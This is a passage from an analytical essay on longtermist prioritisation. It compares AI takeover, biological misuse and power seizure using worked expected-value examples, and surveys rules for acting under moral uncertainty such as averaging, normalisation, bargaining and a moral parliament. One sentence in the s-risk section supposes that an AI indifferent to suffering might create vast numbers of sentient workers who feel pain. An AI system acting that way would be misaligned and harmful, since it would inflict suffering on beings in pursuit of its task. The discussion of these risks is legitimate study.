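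Ben would have to be quite optimistic about AI to set $v$ at 0.6. If an AI-run future would be either as good as ours or worth 1% as much, he would have to put the chance of the better outcome at nearly 60%. But the threshold also depends on how much value the human regime would lose. If Davidson's worries about cruel rulers led Ben to think that a seized regime would lose 60% of the future's value instead of 30%, power seizure would rank first at any $v$ above 0.2.

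### Futures worse than extinction

A regime that filled the future with misery would be worse than extinction, even though extinction would kill everyone alive, so the loss can exceed 100% of the future's value. Researchers call the danger of suffering on an enormous scale an *s-risk*. A sadistic dictator could cause such suffering deliberately. An AI that didn't care about suffering might cause it by creating huge numbers of worker systems that could feel pain, if pain made them work better.

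On the asymmetric views described earlier, future misery matters even when the absence of happy people does not. Other views give weight to both happiness and suffering, but more to suffering. In draft work mentioned in *Better Futures*, MacAskill estimates that someone unsure which moral view is right should give suffering 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness.

Even a small chance of such a future could change Ben's ranking. Suppose that 95% of seized regimes lose 30% of the future's value, but the other 5% create as much suffering as a free future would have contained happiness. If suffering has $w$ times the weight of happiness, the average loss under a regime is

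$$0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.05(1+w).$$

With equal weight ($w = 1$), this is 38.5%, and the loss from power seizure rises from 0.6% to 0.77%. With $w = 10$, it is 83.5%, and the loss from power seizure is 1.67%, more than the 1.4% from takeover. The order changes at about $w = 7.3$, well within MacAskill's range. This assumes that AI takeovers never lead to such suffering. If they sometimes do, power seizure would rank first only at a higher $w$, or possibly not at any $w$.

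Some views of this kind imply that human survival is bad on average. Forethought considers the possibility that there is a limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad. Suppose a future with 100 billion flourishing people is close to the best possible, while suffering keeps getting worse as more beings suffer. Humanity could reach about $10^{22}$ star systems, so a future that used all of them to produce suffering could be more than $10^{22}$ times as bad as the best future is good. A chance of just over one in $10^{22}$ of such a future would then make extinction better than survival. On such a view, Ben would have to count the extinction caused by a pathogen as a benefit to the long-term future.

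Forethought treats this as a reason to doubt that a ceiling on value can justify concentrating on existential risk. Even someone who accepted the view could try to prevent the regimes and AI systems most likely to cause suffering, which is less extreme than welcoming extinction. MacAskill suspects this work is generally a lower priority than improving good futures, partly because he expects people to miss opportunities for happiness more often than they create suffering. He also finds it hard to see what would reliably reduce the risk.

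## Checking how much the far future should count

Critics of longtermism have several reasons for giving the far future less weight than Ben does. How much they matter depends on how much weight he needs. Let $F$ be the number of future lives we would expect without any of the catastrophes in the worked example, and suppose that losing one of them is as bad as one death today. If Ben adds his long-term losses to Ana's expected deaths, the totals are

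$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Misuse: } & 48.4\text{ million} + 0.035\% \times F\\
\text{Takeover: } & 40\text{ million} + 1.4\% \times F\\
\text{Power seizure: } & 0.2\text{ million} + 0.6\% \times F.
\end{aligned}$$

Takeover ranks above misuse when

$$F > \frac{8.4\text{ million}}{1.4\% - 0.035\%} \approx 615\text{ million}.$$

That is less than a tenth of today's population, or under five years of births. Power seizure passes misuse at about 8.5 billion future lives. Both thresholds depend on the example's invented probabilities.

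An argument that shrinks every future loss by the same proportion can't change the order of Ben's long-term losses. It only changes their weight against deaths today. Starting from Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of 100 trillion future lives, each life would have to count for less than about 1/160,000 of a present one before misuse ranked first. (Views that give absent future people no weight at all do go that far for extinction.)

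### If the danger never falls

The future may be much smaller than 100 trillion lives because humanity may not last long. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses a simple model in which the chance of extinction is the same in every century. If that chance is $q$, the expected number of further centuries is

$$(1-q) + (1-q)^2 + \dots = \frac{1-q}{q},$$

which is close to $1/q$ when $q$ is small. A risk of 0.1% per century gives 999 centuries. A risk of 20%, not far above Ord's estimate of one in six for this century, gives only four.

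Thorstad then asks what we would gain by making this century completely safe without changing the risk in later ones. At 20% risk per century, the expected future grows from four centuries to five. At 0.1%, it grows from 999 to 1,000. The gain is one century either way, because later centuries are still as dangerous as before. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point adds half a century if the risk is 2% per century, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%. In this model, a higher risk therefore makes each point of reduction less valuable, although people who think extinction is likely often treat that as a reason to put preventing it first.

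When risk stays high, growth in the value of future centuries raises the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If a century's value rises with the square of its distance from now, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth nearly 50,000 times the value of the present century at a constant risk of 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 times at 20%.

With 10 billion lives per century and a 20% risk, Ben's expected future is 40 billion lives, still about 65 times what he needs to rank takeover above misuse. But a shorter future doesn't reduce the losses from takeover and misuse equally, because the survivors of the 99% die-off may not have time to recover. If their numbers stayed low for all four centuries, the die-off would eliminate nearly as many future lives as extinction, and the long-term loss from misuse would rise from 0.035% to about 0.5%.

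Misuse would then come to about 250 million lives, power seizure to 240 million and takeover to 600 million. Takeover would still rank first, but the other two would be nearly equal. The figure for power seizure may be too low, since a regime would need to survive for only four centuries to spoil the whole future. If the regime destroyed 75% of the value of those four centuries instead of 30%, power seizure would about equal takeover.

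When recovery comes too late to help, takeover ranks above misuse only if more than about 940 million future lives are expected, instead of 615 million. The expected number would fall below that only if extinction were more than 90% likely in every century. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad also criticises longtermist calculations for neglecting changes in population. If only a billion people were born per century, a 20% risk of extinction per century would still leave 4 billion expected future lives, enough to keep takeover first.

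### If AI ends the danger

Longtermists can reply that the risk is high now but will soon fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. The table gives Thorstad's results for the value of removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk, measured in centuries of human life at today's level. If the risk never fell, the value would be 0.1.

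| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The reply works only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares the situation to that of a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts one weekend, they should try hard to survive it. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

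Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at only 1 in 10,000, and an engineered pathogen or a hostile AI could probably reach Mars too. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. Greaves and Tarsney are also unsure that growth helps in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023). If the values of powerful governments and companies are improving over time, faster growth could bring advanced AI before those values have improved enough.

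These are reasons for doubt, but Ben doesn't need to be confident that the danger will end. If the danger lasted two centuries and the risk then fell to 0.01%, the expected future would be about 6,400 centuries, or 64 trillion lives. Even a 1% chance of this would add 640 billion lives to his calculation, 16 times the number he expects if the risk never falls.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every existential risk. This matters a great deal for the ranking because it affects some sources of risk more than others. Suppose a free society would use AI to reach the safe future, but a regime that seized power would leave the risk at 20% per century. Power seizure would then destroy almost all of the future's value instead of 30%, and the loss from it would rise from 0.6% to about 2%,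 above the 1.4% from takeover.

If instead only a single ruler could end the danger, a free society would last about four more centuries, while the regime might last 10,000 centuries. On the total view, the regime's future would be worth far more, even at 70% of the quality, so Ben would have to count the seizure of power as a gain. To rank the seizure, he therefore needs to judge whether AI can make civilisation safe and who would have to control the AI.

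### Counting later lives for less

Another way to give the future less weight is to hold that a life matters less simply because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference. A separate reason to discount the future is that we might not survive to see it. Thorstad points out that a high risk of extinction already provides this second kind of discount. A 20% risk per century is equivalent to a discount of about 0.22% a year.

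Many philosophers reject pure time preference because they can't see why a date should affect how much someone's suffering matters. At 1% a year, preventing one death today would be better than preventing 140 deaths in 500 years. But even people who accept such a rate have less reason than they might think to rank misuse first. With 100 million births a year and a 3% discount rate, all future lives together count for

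$$\frac{100\text{ million}}{0.03} \approx 3.3\text{ billion}$$

present ones. Recovery from the die-off would come too late to count for much, so the relevant threshold is again about 940 million. Takeover comes to about 87 million lives, misuse to 65 million and power seizure to 20 million. The discount rate would have to be nearly 11% a year to put misuse first.

Discounting reduces the harm counted for power seizure much more, because most of that harm in the example comes after the first few decades, when the discount has removed most of its weight. At a 3% discount rate, power seizure would still rank last even if the regime caused the loss of 75% of the future's value.

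### If the effects fade

Ben also assumes that a catastrophe this century will still make a difference in the distant future. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models how quickly that difference could disappear. Suppose we prevent an extinction. The benefit ends if a later catastrophe destroys humanity anyway. It also ends if another intelligent species would have replaced us, since there would then have been a civilisation in either case. If such events happen at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance that our action still matters after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. For a civilisation that stays on Earth and produces value $v$ each year, raising the chance of survival by $p$ is worth

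$$pv\int_0^T e^{-\lambda t}\,dt,$$

where $T$ is when the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If the effects fade long before then, this is about $pv/\lambda$.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on existential risk with spending it on global health, where it would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. He chooses numbers unfavorable to the longtermist option. He assumes that if everyone worked only on survival for a thousand years, humanity's chance of lasting that long would rise by just one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that effort, so it raises the chance by $p = 2 \times 10^{-14}$.

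On these assumptions, if humanity stays on Earth, existential risk ranks higher only if the effects last more than about 80 million years on average. If humanity settles space, later years contain far more people, and about 7,400 years is enough. The result for Earth depends heavily on the pessimistic inputs. If $p$ were one in 10 billion and each future year were worth 100 times as much as Tarsney first assumes, the effects would need to last only about 170 years.

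Fading changes Ben's ranking because extinction is harder to undo than bad government. Anything that could end the effects of extinction could also end a lasting regime's influence, but the regime can also collapse. A similar regime might have arisen later even if this one hadn't. Tarsney concludes that reducing existential risk may do more good than reforming institutions or changing values, partly because people could make those changes later if they failed now.

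The 30% loss from a seized regime already partly allows for this, because it is a 75% loss multiplied by a 40% chance that the regime is permanent. In the fading model, a 75% loss also comes to 30% if the regime's effects fade 2.5 times as fast as extinction's. If they fade more than about 43 times as fast, power seizure ranks below misuse. For example, if extinction's effects last 100,000 years on average, power seizure ranks below misuse when the regime's effects last less than about 2,300 years on average.

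That comparison assumes a civilisation of constant size. If humanity spreads through space, the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, so most of the value comes late. Doubling the rate at which an effect fades then removes about 15/16 of its value, instead of half. With this growth, power seizure falls below misuse if its effects fade only about 2.6 times as fast as those of extinction. The possibility of space settlement therefore makes the future more important, but it can reduce the relative importance of a temporary dictatorship.

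Takeover's top rank is more secure because part of the long-term loss it causes comes from extinction rather than lock-in. If every form of lock-in faded immediately, takeover would still cause the loss of 0.5% of the future, compared with 0.035% for misuse and nothing for power seizure. Ranking takeover above misuse would then require counting about 1.8 billion future lives, up from 615 million.

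MacAskill disagrees that all effects other than extinction eventually fade. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he says that several mechanisms for extremely persistent effects are fairly likely to appear within our lifetimes, though he isn't very confident. If he is right, the loss from a lasting regime should stay roughly where it is in Ben's ranking.

### If nobody can tell what will help

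Even if an effect lasts a million years, we may not know whether it is good. Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) separates an easy version of this problem from a hard one. In the easy version, helping an old woman across the road might delay other people by a few seconds, change which children they conceive, and lead to the birth of a dictator. But not helping her could also lead to a dictator's birth, and we have no reason to think that is more or less likely. The possibilities cancel out in expectation, so we can ignore them.

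Distributing bed nets against malaria is harder to evaluate. The nets save children's lives, which affects the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments that a larger population would do good and that it would do harm. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness.

One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of choosing one. Suppose Ben thinks an AI-run future could reasonably have an expected value anywhere from zero to 80% of ours. The loss from takeover is then between 0.3% and 1.5%. The 0.6% loss from power seizure falls within that range, so he can't say whether takeover or power seizure is worse. He can still rank both above misuse, because the 0.035% loss from misuse is below the whole range.

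The choice of what to fund is less clear. Under a permissive rule that Greaves discusses, an option is acceptable unless another has a higher expected value under every probability assignment Ben considers reasonable. If work against takeover does more good under some assignments and work against power seizure does more under others, Ben may choose either. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen argues that a rule of this kind is in tension with many of the priority rankings effective altruists have proposed.

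Ana largely avoids the problem in Greaves's example because she gives no weight to the later generations whose existence the bed nets affect. This makes her ranking easier to calculate, but it gives Ben no reason to believe that those generations don't matter.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Ben's method also commits him to uncomfortable gambles. If he always maximises expected value, he must prefer a one in $10^{20}$ chance of creating $10^{30}$ happy lives to saving a million people for certain. The gamble creates 10 billion lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such gambles *fanaticism*.

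The case for longtermism can depend on tiny chances of enormous benefits. Allowing for uncertainty, Tarsney calculates that $1 million spent on reducing existential risk is at least 160 billion times as valuable as the same money spent on global health. Nearly all of that advantage comes from a scenario in which an unusually stable civilisation settles space and uses the energy of whole stars to run happy simulated minds. Tarsney gives this scenario only a one-in-a-trillion chance, and the money also has only a tiny chance of affecting whether humanity survives.

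Tarsney suggests testing for this kind of dependence by removing the best and worst outcomes, up to some small probability, and seeing whether the preferred option changes. There is no agreement on how much someone may remove. Tarsney thinks that even a view that sometimes permits ignoring small probabilities would probably require people to put existential risk first when doing so has the higher expected value, but he considers the case borderline.

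Ben's ranking of takeover above misuse passes this test easily. In the example, takeover has a 1.5% probability, and ten years of births provide more than enough future lives to support the ranking. It doesn't depend on humanity reaching other stars, or even surviving the century. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 100 trillion lives, by contrast, comes entirely from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years, so it falls to zero for anyone who ignores chances that small.

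The size of the future matters much more when Ben compares work on takeover with other ways of helping people. With 40 billion future lives at stake, the $10 billion programme against lethal takeover would save an expected 2 million of them and 400,000 people now alive, at about $4,200 per life. That is only slightly better than the $5,000 per life for the best global health charities. With 64 trillion future lives at stake, the cost would fall to about $3 per life.

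A government that funded the whole programme would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing extinction. If the benefit were proportional to spending, someone who gave $1,000 would have about a 1 in 200 billion chance, while the same gift to a health charity would have about a 1 in 5 chance of saving a life. A donor who refused to act on tiny probabilities could agree that takeover is the greatest risk and still give to the health charity.

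## Combining the two valuations under moral uncertainty

Ana and Ben are each sure whose harm counts, but many people are not. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 10% chance that Ben's longtermist valuation is right and a 90% chance that Ana's count of deaths is. Philosophers call these degrees of confidence *credences*. For simplicity, assume she has one budget and each way of spending it would eliminate one source of risk.

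The table shows what she would achieve under each valuation. It assumes a future of $10^{12}$ lives, a hundredth of Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate. The longtermist column includes deaths among people now alive.

| Source prevented | Death count | Longtermist valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 48.4 million | 398 million |
| AI takeover | 40 million | 14 billion |
| Power seizure | 0.2 million | 6 billion |

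Carla now needs a rule that turns her credences and these numbers into a decision. She can then vary the credences and the rule separately to see which determines the result.

Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, think no such rule exists. In their view, Carla should do whatever the true moral theory recommends, even though she can't tell which theory is true. This has some appeal, since a slave-owner who was sincerely unsure whether slavery was wrong still should not have kept slaves. But Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, call it a "singularly unhelpful answer" for people in Carla's position.

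The case for a rule starts from uncertainty about facts. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss a well-known example in which 100 miners are trapped in one of two flooding shafts. Blocking the shaft they are in saves them all, blocking the other drowns them all, and blocking neither leaves 10 dead. You don't know which shaft they are in, so you should block neither, even though you know this isn't the best option. In one sense, then, what a person should do depends on what they know. The sceptics accept this for ignorance about facts but deny that it extends to ignorance about morality. Even if Carla finds the sceptics convincing, she still has to decide how to spend the budget.

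### Following the favoured valuation

The simplest rule is to act on whichever theory has the highest credence. Carla is 90% confident that risks should be ranked by the death count, so she funds work against misuse. She would switch to funding work against takeover if her credence in longtermism passed 50%.

This rule depends on how she counts theories. Suppose she is 60% confident in longtermism but splits that equally among three versions with different accounts of wellbeing. Each version would have 20%, so the rule would follow the death count, which has 40%, even though all three versions rank takeover first. She could avoid this by choosing the option that is most likely to be best. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) calls this rule "My Favourite Option", and it would select takeover.

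Neither version of the rule depends on how much is at stake. Prioritizing takeover risk over misuse risk means losing 8.4 million expected lives on the death count, while the reverse means losing more than 13 billion on the longtermist valuation. Someone who is 49% confident in longtermism may feel this difference should matter.

### Averaging the two valuations

An alternative is to average. Theories of moral uncertainty use the word *choiceworthiness* for how strongly a moral theory supports an option. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, Carla multiplies each option's value on each theory by her credence in that theory, adds the results and picks the highest total. With a longtermist credence of $p$, the value of option $x$ is

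$$p\,V_{\text{long}}(x) + (1-p)\,V_{\text{deaths}}(x).$$

At $p = 10\%$, preventing misuse is worth about 83 million lives, power seizure 600 million and takeover 1.4 billion. Takeover passes misuse when

$$p \times 13.64\text{ billion} > (1-p) \times 8.4\text{ million},$$

or when $p$ is above about 0.06%. Carla could be more than 99.9% confident in the death count and still have to fund takeover. With $10^{14}$ future lives, the threshold is a hundred times lower. If humanity can expect only four more centuries, as it can when extinction risk stays at 20% per century, the threshold is a little over 2%.

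MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend this rule in their book *Moral Uncertainty*. One of their arguments is that people already handle uncertainty about facts by maximising expected value, so this should also be the standard approach to moral uncertainty. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that moral theories may have no shared unit, whereas a gambler can measure every casino outcome in dollars.

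Greaves and Ord show how much the unit matters. One population has 4 people with an average wellbeing of 50, and another has 16 people with an average of 25. Someone who is equally confident in the total view and in the view that only the average counts might calculate

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(400-200) + \tfrac{1}{2}(25-50) = 87.5,$$

and prefer the larger population. But the average view gives only the order of the populations and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Multiplying all its numbers by a million leaves the view unchanged and reverses the decision.

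Carla's two valuations are easier to compare because a present person's death is equally bad on both. Greaves and Ord call this kind of comparison *content-based*. It would be much harder if Carla were drawn to Frick's view that humanity is valuable in itself, because that view doesn't specify how much humanity's survival matters relative to individual deaths.

#### Domination by the largest stakes

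Greaves and Ord use a content-based comparison to test how often the total view would determine the decision. They assume that humanity will last another million years on average, with 7 billion people per century. They also assume that the present generation can reduce the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing. That sacrifice is equivalent to 7 million lives, and it saves 700 million future lives in expectation. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view, so a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough to make the sacrifice worthwhile.

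They also prove, more generally, that as the number of possible future people grows, the total view eventually outweighs the average view, presentism, necessitarianism and several others, however little credence we give it. The proof doesn't cover theories whose rankings are incomplete or cyclic, which excludes some asymmetric views.

Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's wellbeing. In a credence-weighted average, a 40% credence in the total view and a 10% credence in a critical level of $\alpha$ have the same effect as a 50% credence in a critical level of $\alpha/5$. If Carla gave enough credence to high critical levels and expected mediocre future lives, the combined view would count those lives as a loss, and their large number would weigh against preventing extinction.

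Greaves and Ord agree that averaging sometimes goes wrong. For example, a minute credence in the theory that setting cats on fire is extraordinarily good shouldn't make anyone do it. But they think the total view has too much support for an honest enquirer to give it a credence below about 1%. They compare acting on a credence of that size to insuring a house against a fire that will probably never happen. Carla's 10% is well above their minimum, so objections to acting on tiny probabilities don't apply to her credence.

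The insurance comparison is weaker when the less likely theory has even larger stakes. Suppose Carla moves one percentage point of credence from the death count to a theory on which suffering makes the average future life 20 times as bad as Ben thinks it is good. The average value of adding a future life becomes

$$0.10 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-20) = -0.10.$$

If the future is large enough, preventing extinction would now count as harmful because of a theory Carla is 99% sure is false. If she accepts a 10% credence in longtermism as a good reason to put takeover first, she has to explain why this result is unacceptable.

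### Scaling the scores from 0 to 1

Normalisation prevents a theory from winning just by using bigger numbers. In its simplest form, each theory's worst option gets 0, its best gets 1, and the others fall in between:

$$s(x) = \frac{V(x) - V_{\min}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}.$$

On the death count, misuse scores 1 and power seizure 0. Takeover scores

$$\frac{40 - 0.2}{48.4 - 0.2} \approx 0.83.$$

On the longtermist valuation, takeover scores 1 and misuse 0. Power seizure scores

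$$\frac{0.6 - 0.035}{1.4 - 0.035} \approx 0.41.$$

The last column gives the average for Carla, with 90% of the weight on the death count.

| Source prevented | Death count | Longtermist valuation | Carla's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| AI takeover | 0.83 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Power seizure | 0 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

Misuse now ranks first. Takeover passes it when

$$p + 0.83(1-p) > 1-p,$$

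which happens when $p$ is above about 15%. That is well below 50% because takeover does nearly as well as misuse on the death count, while misuse comes last on the longtermist valuation. Power seizure passes misuse at about 71% but never passes takeover, because both valuations rank takeover higher.

The size of the future has almost no effect on these scores. If astronomers discovered that humanity could last a thousand times longer, all the longtermist values would rise together and the scaled values would stay the same. Carla avoids domination, but she has to ignore a discovery that seems relevant to how much is at stake.

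MacAskill and colleagues' book discusses scaling each theory's scores to have the same variance, or spread around their average. If Carla gives the three options equal weight when calculating the variance, the threshold is 14% instead of 15%.

A more serious problem is that the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose Carla learns that nobody can prevent power seizure and removes it. Takeover now ranks last by death count, so its score on that measure drops from 0.83 to 0, and the longtermist credence needed to choose it rises from 15% to 50%. At a credence of 30%, Carla would switch from takeover to misuse, even though she would never have chosen the option she removed.

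*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) suggests fixing this by leaving out, when setting the scale, any option that is worse than some other option according to every theory. Both valuations rank power seizure below takeover, so power seizure would no longer affect the result. But then only two options would determine the scale, the threshold would be 50% whether or not power seizure was on the list, and scaled averaging would always agree with the favoured valuation. Scaling across all the options anyone could ever have would also avoid the problem, but someone would have to specify what those options are.

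### Splitting the budget

Carla might prefer to spend 10% of the money on takeover and 90% on misuse. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this *proportionality* and think it is common sense for donors. In their example, Jane can't decide between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens, and it seems natural for her to fund both. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a similar split for a donor who is 60% confident in a theory that favours global health and 40% confident in one that favours future generations.

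In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) explains why Open Philanthropy, the funder he then ran, divides its money among worldviews instead of backing the most likely one. A worldview here can include debatable beliefs about facts and methods as well as values. His reasons differ from those of investors, who diversify partly to avoid ruin. A charity doesn't go bankrupt if its grants achieve nothing, and Open Philanthropy aimed to be neutral about risk. Karnofsky argues that diversifying can maximise expected value if the uncertainty is strong enough and each worldview's best opportunities run out. People with different values might also agree in advance to diversify if they didn't know which of them would control the money. Finally, a funder with staff in many fields can change direction more easily if it changes its mind.

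The split can depend on more than credence. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) also considers how much value is at stake according to each worldview, along with "fairness agreements" between worldviews. Using the value at stake would make the split more responsive to large differences in stakes, but it would again require a common unit.

Carla would also spend some of her money on power seizure if spending on each risk had diminishing returns. Suppose the first dollar spent on either risk removes the same fraction of that risk. The longtermist part of her budget would go to takeover at first, because takeover's long-term loss is 1.4% of the future and power seizure's is 0.6%. Once an extra dollar spent on takeover achieved less than about 43% as much as the first, power seizure would become the better use of the longtermist share.

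Splitting a budget only works if half the money does some good, and some choices can't be split at all. A legislator can't vote 10% for a ban on a technology and 90% against it. Partial measures may even be worse than choosing a side. In one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, 10 giraffes and 20 canaries are trapped in separate flooding shafts, and you are unsure whether all the animals count equally or a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it, and blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. Dividing the bricks between the shafts washes debris into both and kills all the animals, which is the worst outcome on either view. Similarly, if a programme to secure AI systems fails whenever it leaves one weakness open, carrying out half of it may prevent no harm.

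### Bargaining between valuations

Splitting the budget can also lead Carla to work against herself. If she replaces the death count with a present-generation valuation that includes lost benefits, that valuation might favour faster AI progress, while Ben's favours slowing down. If she is equally confident in both and gives half her money to a campaign for each, the two may cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe the same problem for a donor who funds fertility and contraception programmes at once. They propose treating moral theories as if they had representatives who could make deals. Both of the donor's theories rank malaria nets second best, and above funding two programmes that cancel out, so the representatives could agree to fund nets. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) examines a similar approach, in which representatives receive resources in proportion to credence before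 they bargain.

Preventing power seizures could play the same role for Carla. In this new case, it would not rank first on either valuation, but a lasting regime is a serious loss on both. Suppose it has a scaled score of 0.7 on both valuations, while each campaign scores 1 on a different valuation and 0 on the other. A coin toss between the campaigns has an expected score of 0.5 on each valuation, so both representatives would do better to agree to spend the whole budget on preventing power seizures.

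The representatives couldn't make this deal in the original choice between misuse, takeover and power seizure. Both valuations rank takeover above power seizure in that choice, so the representatives would never settle on power seizure.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt turn the idea of bargaining into a formula. They adapt the *Nash bargaining solution*, which economists use to predict how people will divide the gains from a deal, and choose the option that maximises

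$$\prod_i \big(u_i(x) - d_i\big)^{p_i}.$$

$u_i(x)$ is the value of option $x$ on theory $i$, $p_i$ is the credence in that theory, and $d_i$ is the value on that theory if the bargaining fails. Because the formula multiplies the gains, an option with no gain on one theory has a product of zero, however large its gains on the others. The theories don't need a common unit, since doubling all of one theory's values doesn't change which option wins. If the compromise scores 0.7 on both theories, as in one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, and failure is set at zero for both, the compromise wins at any longtermist credence between 30% and 70%.

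If Carla averaged the scaled scores, she would choose the compromise over the same range. But she would never choose it if it scored only 0.45 on each valuation, because at least one of the campaigns would always average 0.5 or more. Newberry and Ord consider this a weakness when each theory's best option is barely acceptable on the other, and they think an intermediate option might then be more appropriate. Under the Nash formula, she would not choose the 0.45 compromise either if she could toss a coin between the campaigns, because the coin toss has a higher expected score on both valuations.

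#### When the bargaining fails

Moral theories don't really negotiate, so it isn't clear what "failure" means. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several possibilities, including doing nothing, following one theory picked at random, and giving each theory the score of its worst available option. Which one is used makes a large difference in Carla's original problem, with the death count at 90% and money that is equally effective however she divides it.

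If each valuation gets its lowest score among all three options when bargaining fails, the formula gives nearly 60% of the budget to takeover. The death count's lowest score comes from power seizure, so even a budget that goes mostly to takeover scores much better on that valuation than failure does. If Carla considers only misuse and takeover, the death count's lowest score is 0.83, which comes from takeover. A budget that goes mostly to takeover is then only slightly better than failure on the death count, and the formula gives takeover only 10%, the same as a proportional split.

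Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of averaging is better than Nash bargaining. One of their reasons is that Nash bargaining rates a coin toss for the whole budget as highly as dividing it when the expected results are equal, whereas people who want to divide their donations usually don't want to toss a coin.

Another reason is that the result depends on whether Carla makes her decisions separately or together. In one of their examples, Jenny is equally torn between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She has to decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give $1 million to local homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. Utilitarianism slightly favours the killing and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes the killing. If Jenny takes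 each decision separately, the formula recommends a coin toss for each. If she takes them together, it recommends not killing and giving the money to reduce extinction risk. That is close to ideal on both theories, but nobody can consider all their decisions at once.

#### A moral parliament

Newberry and Ord develop the *moral parliament*, an idea Bostrom suggested in 2006. Carla imagines 100 delegates, 10 longtermists and 90 who count deaths, who negotiate and then vote on what she should do. While negotiating, they believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, which gives even a large majority a reason to make deals with small groups. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so Carla never ends up with an option that almost no delegate supported.

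If the budget is the only decision, the 10 longtermists have nothing to trade, and the parliament funds work on misuse. A second decision can make a deal possible. Suppose there are 20 longtermists, and the parliament must also choose between funding hospitals and storing seeds for survivors of a catastrophe. The other 80 delegates care as much about hospitals as they do about the whole range of scores in the first decision, while the longtermists only slightly prefer the seed stores. Without a deal, the 80 believe there is a 20% chance that they will lose the hospitals. Both groups gain if the longtermists agree to fund the hospitals and the 80 agree to fund work on takeover, which lowers the 80's expected score in the first decision by only $0.8 \times 0.17$, or about 0.14.

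Voting can also produce cycles. Suppose Carla is equally confident in three valuations. The death count ranks misuse first, then takeover, then power seizure. Ben's valuation ranks takeover first, then power seizure, then misuse. The third is a longtermist valuation on which an AI-run future would be as good as ours, so it ranks power seizure first, then misuse, then takeover. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer misuse to takeover, two-thirds prefer takeover to power seizure, and two-thirds prefer power seizure to misuse. If Carla puts these choices to the parliament one at a time, the order of the votes could determine where the money goes. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect, but note that avoiding it would push Carla back towards averaging, where the largest stakes dominate.

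### Checking whether the rule decides

The table compares the results for Carla's original choice. The last column shows the longtermist credence at which takeover starts to rank above misuse or, for the split, to receive more money than misuse.

| Rule | Carla's choice at 10% | Takeover passes misuse at |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured valuation | Misuse | 50% |
| Average, counted in lives | Takeover | 0.06% |
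| Average, scaled from 0 to 1 | Misuse | 15% |
| Budget split by credence | 90% misuse, 10% takeover | 50% |

These rules agree on which source should get most or all of the money when Carla's longtermist credence is below 0.06% or above 50%. Between those values, her choice of rule can matter more than another year of reading population ethics. Moving her credence from 1% to 14% would change only how she split the budget, while switching from the scaled average to the average in lives would change her decision at any credence in that range.

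The *Moral Parliament Tool* shows similar disagreement with more theories and projects. The research organisation Rethink Priorities built the tool to let donors choose delegates and compare rules. In one test, it modelled the effective altruism community using a 2019 survey, with utilitarians of various kinds holding two-thirds of the seats. Nine hypothetical projects competed for the money, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

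Following the favoured theory sent the money to preventing catastrophes. Averaging across theories funded work on AI and shrimp welfare, which both have enormous stakes on some theories. Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting, in which delegates can support several options, spread the money more widely. Nash bargaining and a "moral marketplace", in which each theory determines how its own share of the budget is spent, spread it most widely.

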